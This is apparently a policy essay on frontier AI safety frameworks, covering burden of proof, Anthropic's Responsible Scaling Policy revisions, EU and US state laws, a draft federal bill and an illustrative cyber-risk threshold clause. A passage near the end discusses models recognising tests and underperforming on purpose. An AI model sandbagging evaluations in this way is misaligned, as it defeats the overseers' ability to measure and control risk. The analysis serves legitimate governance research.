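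The best-available-technology version benefits in the same way from putting the burden of proof on the proponent. A company that can sell a product until someone proves it dangerous has a reason not to investigate. Sachs blames this incentive for the state of American chemical regulation in 2011, when the government had to prove an unreasonable risk before it could restrict a chemical, and basic toxicity data were missing for most chemicals in household goods. A developer that must install costly filters unless it can show they are unnecessary has a reason to build better tests.

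A simple rule still leaves room for motivated judgement, since the developer can argue about whether a risk is "appreciable". Sachs suggests a remedy when he points out that a legislature can put a cost-benefit test inside the burden of proof. In the invented case, a risk would be appreciable if p were above 4%. To avoid installing the filters, a developer would have to show that p was no higher than 4%, but not that it was zero.

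By the same test, a ban would require a much higher probability of harm. Even if the model certainly had the capability, the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar harm would have to be about 10% or more, ten times the figure in the example, for withholding the model at a cost of $50 billion a year to be better than releasing it with filters.

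## What makes a triggered mitigation mandatory?

A well-chosen trigger achieves little if the developer can drop the rule once it becomes expensive. Stewart's versions of the precautionary principle assume a regulator who can prevent that. An agency writes the limit, an inspector checks the factory, and a court can fine the owner. Under a safety framework, the developer writes the rule, decides whether its own model has met the trigger, and can amend the rule later.

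A developer that "must" apply a mitigation under its framework may only have promised to do so. If it breaks the promise, it loses some trust but pays no fine. The law may instead require the company to publish a policy and follow it, so that the state enforces rules the company wrote. Or the law may set the duty itself, as when EPA limits a paper mill's emissions.

Until 2025, nearly all of AI developers' commitments on dangerous capabilities were voluntary, and some still are. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

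### How Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic described its early policies as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

The promise always had an exception, which later broadened. Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, trace it to the first version, from 2023, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, from October 2024, applied the exception to much less extreme circumstances. If another developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world,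 Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its model would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. It also divided the old commitments into steps Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors and steps it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic's own commitments are modest. It will keep its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. If its models could carry out high-stakes sabotage, it will describe their capabilities and how it monitors them. At the threshold for automated research, it will pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that the company says are not "hard commitments". Security against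 state-level thieves is now among the steps for the whole industry.

Three more revisions followed by the end of May. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons. Some of these changes strengthened the policy, and Anthropic logged them all, but no outside body had to agree to any of them.

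### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason was that if it stopped to build stronger safeguards while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

It also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. If declaring a threshold crossed means a company must adopt very expensive mitigations, or even pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. EPA behaved similarly when listing a toxic air pollutant seemed to require zero emissions. It listed only eight in twenty years.

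Anthropic's record fits the argument. In February 2026, under the old policy, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached even the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. In November, it told investors that it had met a threshold based on the higher one. Under version 2.2, that declaration would have required security able to stop state-level thieves, and the company would have had to pause if it couldn't provide it. Under the current policy, it mainly had to pursue its Roadmap goals. The models had also improved a great deal in those nine months, so the lighter consequences may not explain the change. But if they do, Anthropic reported more honestly on whether it had met the threshold only because meeting it required less, which is a bad result for anyone who wanted the mitigations.

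The Roadmap has produced some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to have by January 1, 2027 an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. It met this goal on October 6. The same page archives goals that Anthropic has "meaningfully modified", so readers can see when the company lowers a target, though they can't prevent it.

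### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to accept it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the commitment and rely on the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

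Williams and Freund still see drawbacks. A pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic believed its own warnings, and the company won't achieve the same effect by admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while defending a release. Other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

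Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreeing that it was better to abandon the promises openly than to break them later, but insisting that Anthropic did break them, after people had relied on them. The evidence includes an old online exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Mowshowitz concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent."

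Hubinger says in his defence that he had described where the lines were and hadn't claimed they would never move. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that developers don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. That may be true, and Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable, but it is an argument against making the promise in 2023. For more than two years, Anthropic benefited because people, including some of its own staff, believed the policy was binding. A regulator who had granted a factory a permit on the same terms would feel cheated.

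Mowshowitz offered a test, promising to admit the mistake publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was importantly costly. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced something that might qualify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive sets out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic has already taken towards them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the main ones:

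- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to improve their security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving later ones.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months.

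Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks is about half of it. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

These steps go well beyond what the policy requires, which weakens the view that Anthropic will do nothing that hurts its business. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. No rule did either, and the delay ends when the company is satisfied with its progress. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop entirely if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The old trigger now depends on the company's own judgment,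 so a competitor or a government can't plan around it.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Other developers have reserved similar freedoms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

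Google DeepMind is less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some mitigations as recommendations for the industry collectively and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. A year later, Anthropic also separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. It now requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any Risk Report that partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

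The reasoning behind these clauses is sound but incomplete. A filter prevents much less harm if attackers can switch to a competitor's unguarded model. In the invented example of a $200 million filter, this raised the trigger from 4% to 20%.

This reasoning causes trouble when several developers use it. Suppose the first developer to drop its filters creates 90% of the possible harm, and the next two add 5% each. Those two can each say truthfully that they add little. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the careless developer's limits how far they can fall, but the minimum still depends on the weakest competitor. American air pollution law instead bases the minimum for existing plants on the best-performing 12%, so a plant can't justify a worse filter by pointing to another plant that has none.

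The exception in Anthropic's old policy applied when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that under the current policy, Anthropic is willing to reach the thresholds first.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making mitigation a legal duty. A developer whose model exceeds the training-compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the European Commission. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, unless it can substantiate that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk and the Commission accepts the argument. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, as in Stewart's best-available-technology principle, although this comparison appears in neither the Act nor Stewart's work.

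A developer that doesn't sign the Code of Practice, such as Meta, has to show by other adequate means that it complies with these duties. Signatories define their own capability tiers and choose their mitigations, but they have to justify both to the AI Office.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a specific mitigation, but only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. So the developer has to justify its own choices, and the Commission needs evidence, though not proof that the model is dangerous, before it can impose different ones.

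American states mostly enforce the developer's own policy. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure, and took effect on January 1, 2026, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and apply mitigations. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what a developer should do when a model reaches one.

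A developer can also change its framework, and with it its commitments, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so a commitment that appears only in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may have no legal force under SB 53. The state's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies.

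Under SB 53, California's attorney general has to prove a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company that skipped the $200 million filters it had promised would save 200 times the maximum fine for a single violation. The law therefore relies mainly on embarrassment to make companies comply, though a public finding that a company ignored its own safety policy would embarrass it more than a newsletter's complaint. In Europe, a company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined $1.5 billion for breaching its duties.

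New York came closer to a legal limit with the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had the bill rewritten along the lines of SB 53, which has no such ban. Starting January 1, 2027, the rewritten law will require large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

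Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, follows the same general pattern. It also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so. The audits address the complaint that developers assess their own compliance. But an auditor still needs something definite to check, and a promise to make a "strong argument" is much harder to audit than a promise to run a named classifier.

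| Rule | Who sets the capability threshold | What mitigation it requires | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The Act sets a compute threshold; signatories define their own capability tiers | Appropriate mitigation of systemic risks | The developer must justify its choices; the Commission must substantiate a concern before it imposes a specific mitigation |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The attorney general must prove that the developer broke the law or its framework |
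| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The state must prove a violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The state must prove a violation; independent auditors review developers from 2028 |

None of the three state laws would have prevented Anthropic from rewriting its policy in February. The EU Act doesn't prevent this either, but the company would still have to mitigate systemic risk under it after the rewrite.

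### The draft bill in Congress

Williams and Freund had urged Anthropic to push harder for regulation. In October 2026, Politico published a 37-page draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's name does not appear in the draft, but Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, acknowledged that it was the company's work.

The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of a developer's best model could triple between two assessments. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

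Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out what the department would have to show to suspend a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

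In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

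The bill reverses the burden of proof in Stewart's best-available-technology version, because the developer may proceed unless the government shows that a catastrophe is imminent. It also comes close to failing the non-preclusion version, the weakest of the four, under which uncertainty about a substantial risk doesn't bar a regulator from acting. This comparison is an inference, and courts might interpret "imminent" more loosely than people do in ordinary speech.

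The Astra case shows the difference. OpenAI tightened security around the model as soon as it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and took another 25 days to confirm it. Until then, the Commerce Department could hardly have convinced a court that the danger was imminent, because even OpenAI didn't know whether the capability existed. The initial 45 days would have been long enough to finish the tests, but to get that time the department would have had to prove most of what the tests were meant to find out. In biology, where a laboratory trial can outlast the model being tested, the evidence might never arrive in time.

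The draft took its figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California's SB 53, and Cimino defended the draft on that basis. But SB 53 uses the figures to define the risks that a developer must plan for, so lower figures would mean more planning, while the draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene.

Cimino, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that governments could abuse it, but added that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse after export controls led it to suspend Fable 5 in June. Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from that episode, arguing that because the government already takes models down before arguing its case, Congress should give it a formal procedure that a developer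 can quickly challenge in court.

A high standard of proof for blocking a model is easier to defend than the critics acknowledge. In the invented example, the chance of catastrophe had to be much higher to justify withholding the model than to justify installing filters. The draft's larger fault is that it gives the government so few options short of blocking a release. Hashim, who credits the draft with good provisions on company security, points out that it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The department could ask a court to stop a release, but it couldn't require better filters for a model that was merely worrying.

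The draft would also override the parts of state law that cover public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the criticism, Cimino promised to revise that section and said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. By November 30, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas.

Amodei's new principles also include a legally required mitigation, under which developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. At the current doubling time, the leading models' time horizon grows by about 46% in 60 days and 76% in 90, compared with 9% during the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The government wouldn't have to prove that a particular model was dangerous before the wait began, but Congress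 would have to define "significantly more powerful".

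## How would a threshold rule that uses both versions work?

Current laws mostly leave developers to decide how much evidence obliges them to act. A rule could settle that in advance by taking its trigger from the margin-of-safety version and its safeguards from the best-available-technology version. The clause below, including its numbers, is only an illustration. No legislature or developer has adopted it, and Stewart, who rejected the stronger versions, proposed nothing like it. It covers cyberattacks because experts can test those directly.

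1. Scope: The clause covers a capability if experts can describe a plausible route, step by step, from the model to a cyberattack that does at least $100 billion in damage.
2. Trigger: The developer must act once a model's measured time horizon reaches 6.7 hours, one-sixth of the 40-hour level of concern.
3. Rule-out test: Below 40 hours, the developer may skip the required mitigations if it shows, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at the complete attack.
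4. Required mitigations: Otherwise, the developer must apply every mitigation on a published list before it releases the model. Each list expires six months after its date.
5. Residual risk: The developer may release the model only if the remaining chance that someone uses it for such an attack is at most 1 in 1,000 a year. If the chance is higher, the developer must withhold the model unless the regulator publicly accepts the risk.

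The leading models already do week-long tasks, so a clause written in December 2026 would need a higher level of concern and longer tests.

### What Stewart's versions supply

The rule's scope comes from the phrase "uncertain potential for substantial harm", which the best-available-technology and prohibitory versions share. Applying this phrase requires a test of plausibility, and the industry already uses one. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reserves safety frameworks for severe harms with a "credible pathway" and states that a credible risk may be unlikely. So experts need to describe a route to harm with no impossible step, but they don't need to estimate its probability.

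Someone still has to choose how much harm counts. The developer xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the British government, in its risk register, classes an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds. A high figure keeps the clause short, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that developers who concentrate on novel, extreme attacks can overlook ordinary ones such as phishing, which AI may make far more common.

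The margin-of-safety version supplies the trigger. Someone must choose the level of concern and the allowances for measurement error, the elicitation gap and growth. Together, these allowances make up the factor of six. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that developers often omit such margins, although the EU Code requires them.

The rule-out test applies the best-available-technology version's exception for "no appreciable risk", using a success rate and a confidence level to define "appreciable". A model passes if it fails 299 times in a row, which even a safe model may not do. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the tolerated rate, would pass only about 22% of the time (0.995<sup>299</sup>). To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need a true success rate of no more than about 1 in 2,800. A longer test that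 allowed a few successes would pass more of the safe models, but it would cost more to run.

The main requirement of the best-available-technology version is its list of mitigations, and someone must choose what goes on the list and how long it lasts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template not presented as ideal, shows what such a list might contain. Its cyber tier has identity checks for users who want advanced abilities, monitoring to catch criminals, and filters. For biology, it adds that testers must fail to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attacks, which makes it harder for a developer to comply with a filter that does little.

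The residual-risk check sets a limit, as in the margin-of-safety version, and applies the consequence from the prohibitory version if the limit is exceeded. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act has followed a similar order since 1990, with technology requirements first and a review of the remaining risk later. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is the hardest number to choose, and several other numbers depend on it.

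### Deriving the numbers from an acceptable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving capability thresholds in three steps. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, the highest likelihood of a given harm that it will accept. It then maps the ways a model could lead to that harm. Finally, it works out the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

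Suppose that ten groups a year would make a serious attempt at the attack with the model's help, and that one success in 100 would do $100 billion in damage. If s is the model's success rate, then:

yearly chance of the harm ≈ 10 × s × 0.01

Setting this to 1 in 1,000 gives s = 1%, the rate in the rule-out test. A developer could look for the level of concern in the same way, by running the attack on models with different time horizons and noting the horizon at which the success rate first passes 1%. That would connect the 40 hours to a harm, which the time horizon doesn't do by itself.

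Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies mostly considered whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and seldom considered how likely that harm was. Thresholds set that way can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or defenders may have prepared. But estimating likelihood requires guesses, such as how many groups would attempt an attack. If the guess is 100 groups instead of ten, the tolerated success rate falls to 0.1%, and the rule-out test needs about 3,000 failures.

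The acceptable risk varies even more than the guesses. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. METR's template gives a much higher example limit, a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the clause's limit were 1 in a million, the same arithmetic would require 300,000 failures in a row. A developer could hardly meet that limit through attack tests alone, and would also need evidence about attackers and defences.

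Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to "inform, but not determine" decisions because risk estimates are so unreliable. They would object to the residual-risk check, in which a single estimate can block a release. In their view, a company that exceeded the limit might instead have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by contrast, recommends that developers match warning signs to controls in advance, with as little discretion as possible, and publish conservative numbers until better ones exist.

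The case for allowing little discretion is strong for the trigger and the rule-out test, where a wrong number usually leads to some unnecessary filters. The case is weaker where a wrong number could keep everyone from using a useful model, so the clause lets a regulator accept a risk above the limit if it does so publicly.

Jackson and colleagues object to fixed cut-offs altogether. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables where each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it. New test results or crime figures would update the whole estimate. This would handle uncertainty better than multiplying three guesses. But a developer still has to decide whether to release a model, so someone must choose a cut-off for the final probability.

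### Three invented models

Suppose a developer applies the clause to three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar. As in the earlier example of theft, the required mitigations stop 95% of misuse and the chance of theft is 10%, so 14.5% of the original risk remains.

| Model | Time horizon | Attack test | Yearly risk without safeguards | Yearly risk with safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 hours | Not required | Not estimated | Not estimated | Release |
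| Birch | 15 hours | No successes in 60 attempts | Up to 0.5% | Up to 0.07% | Release with the required mitigations |
| Cedar | 60 hours | Succeeds 20% of the time | 2% | 0.29% | Withhold, or accept the risk |

Alder is well below the trigger, so the developer can release it without cyber safeguards. Under the best-available-technology version alone, even Alder might need them, because someone could always call its risk uncertain. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the developer's next model could reach the trigger in about four months. The clause would also have to specify the interval between tests, because its growth factor of 2 covers only one doubling.

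Birch has passed the trigger but not the level of concern. Its 60 failures show only that its success rate is probably below 5%, and the limit is 1%. The developer can run the attack another 239 times or install the safeguards. If it installs them, the risk is within the limit even if Birch succeeds 5% of the time. If Birch is harmless, further tests could mean the developer no longer has to follow the list.

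Cedar is above the level of concern, and the best available safeguards leave nearly three times the acceptable risk of 0.1% a year. Better filters alone can't reduce the risk enough, because theft accounts for 0.2% a year. Limiting Cedar to trustworthy users would leave that 0.2%, and so would cancelling the release if the developer kept the weights and they remained as easy to steal. To get below 0.1%, the developer would have to do something like raise the share of misuse it stops from 95% to 98% and cut the chance of theft from 10% to 3%.

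If nobody can do that yet, the best-available-technology version requires nothing more. A regulator can then apply the prohibitory version, which here has to cover keeping the weights as well as releasing the model. Waiting for better safeguards amounts to imposing this ban temporarily. Otherwise, the regulator accepts a 0.29% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack.

Adding a second limit wouldn't avoid the choice. Koessler and colleagues write that many industries set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower one, above which operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks between the limits, a regulator could instead require the best available technology. If the clause had an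 upper limit of 1 in 100, the developer could release Cedar with the required mitigations. But the regulator would have accepted Cedar's risk by setting that limit, and it would have to decide again for a more dangerous successor.

An expected-cost test would favour release. The remaining expected damage is $290 million a year, far less than the $50 billion in benefits assumed earlier to be lost by withholding a model. A regulator that withheld Cedar would need another reason, such as believing that damage could far exceed $100 billion or distrusting the 0.29% estimate.

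Cedar also shows that a check just before release comes too late to prevent theft. METR's template requires developers to protect against most thieves before they build a model that reaches the cyber tier, and leaves identity checks and filters until release. The clause would be better if it divided its requirements the same way.

### What the Berkeley recommendations would change

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, so nobody could accept Cedar's risk if it counted as intolerable. They would also set some thresholds without counting safeguards, because users could bypass or remove virtually all of them. That judgement about safeguards, made in February 2025, still holds for models whose weights anyone can download,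 but it looks dated for hosted models with good classifiers.

Raman and colleagues also want a margin of safety, so they set their thresholds at a "substantial" increase in danger, before it becomes "severe". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it improves the accuracy or completeness of attack plans by 25 percentage points. On other scales, it crosses if it raises a novice's performance halfway to an expert's and the gain is at least 10 points.

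Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial shows how strict this is. Claude Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 points, from 25% to 63%, which is well over the Berkeley threshold. Anthropic used a ratio and put the same result within its acceptable range. Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 17 points is below the threshold. Raman and colleagues suggest that evaluators could run a larger study if the upper end of the confidence interval reaches the threshold. Sonnet 4's score had a margin of error of 11 points, so its gain may be as high as 28, which would call for a larger trial.

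Read literally, the Berkeley thresholds would therefore have classed Opus 4 as an intolerable risk in May 2025, although the group accepts that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management instead of a halt. That classification would have been reasonable if Anthropic had planned to publish the weights, but for a hosted model it ignores the developer's effective safeguards.

The clause has no obvious trigger score for biology, because developers have no level of concern there that could be divided to produce one. METR's template instead presumes that a model has reached the biology threshold if its benchmark results are similar to those of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. This avoids arguments about the right score, but it fixes the trigger at what models could do in mid-2025.

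### Who should choose the numbers?

Developers know their own models best and can change a threshold within days, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient one. CSET points out that the EU Code limits this problem by making developers define their risk tiers beforehand. Developers still choose how much risk to accept, but they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release.

Outside evaluators can compare several companies' models and have less reason to want a particular result, but they are often not fully independent. According to Ziosi and colleagues, in many audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes stop publication of a bad result. They list remedies such as pooled funding, rotating assignments among auditors on a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Few organizations have the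 expertise and computing power for this work, so rotation might not change much at first.

Regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors for this job. In a survey cited by Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Even the Frontier Model Forum accepts that the trade-off between risk and benefit requires public discussion. However, regulators may lack technical staff and act slowly.

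Each party would do the work it knows most about. A regulator would set the size of harm, the confidence level and the yearly risk limit, and could use government intelligence to estimate how many groups might attempt an attack. Outside evaluators would measure the time horizon, run the rule-out test and estimate the elicitation gap. The developer would forecast growth and propose mitigations for the list, subject to the regulator's approval. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly suggests using third-party audits to make companies' risk measurements more consistent. A good check on the result, from Raman and colleagues, is whether several evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict on a model.

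### Signs that the clause is failing

A developer could repeat the rule-out test until its model passes. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer ran ten separate tests and reported only the best result, that chance would rise to about 40%. The regulator should therefore make developers register each test in advance and report every attempt. If outside testers or real attackers often succeed with models that passed, the tests are too easy to pass or the developers chose them so their models would pass.

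A model might also recognise a test and perform worse on purpose. Raman and colleagues suggest treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell tests from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They have little confidence in the figure, because a model could deliberately answer such questions at random. A more useful sign would be clearly greater capability in everyday work than in tests.

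A company could cut the margin after seeing a result. Suppose a model scores 7 hours, just above the trigger, and a week later the company lowers its allowance for the elicitation gap from 1.5 to 1.2. The trigger rises to 8.3 hours, and the model no longer needs safeguards. Better testing might justify the change, but honest corrections would sometimes make the trigger stricter. If a public log showed that every change loosened the rule soon after a model scored above the trigger, that would suggest the company was changing the margin to avoid safeguards. The regulator could apply new margins only to models that the company hasn't yet tested.

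In a 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important cyber tasks. Jackson and colleagues found that the company later dropped the figure, but they could not discover why. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but outsiders can't judge it because the company hasn't published it.

The residual-risk check gives developers a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warn. If estimates for very different models all came out just under 1 in 1,000, someone would probably have worked backwards from the limit. To make this harder, a company could have separate assessors estimate the number of attackers, the success rate and the damage, so that no single assessor controls the result.

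The total risk can also grow while every model passes. Ten models, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of contributing to a separate catastrophe, together carry a yearly risk of about 1%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and a rise in serious incidents without any failed checks would reveal it. A regulator could set one limit for all frontier models together. American regulators set a small precedent with rocket launches when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Dividing a combined limit among competing AI companies would be much harder, especially when a new one entered the market.

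The list of mitigations will become outdated faster than the rest of the rule. Anthropic had to replace a classifier for Claude Fable 5 within three weeks of launch, so a list meant to last six months could be outdated for most of that time. The clearest sign that the list is outdated is a newer published attack that defeats a mitigation on it.

An expiry date on the list of mitigations helps only if someone is worse off when the list expires. If the old list stays in force after that date, developers have no reason to press for a new one. If releases stop until the regulator publishes a replacement, developers will press hard for one, though perhaps only for the old list with a new date. To guard against that, the regulator should have to publish, with each new list, the attacks it has tried against every mitigation since the previous list.
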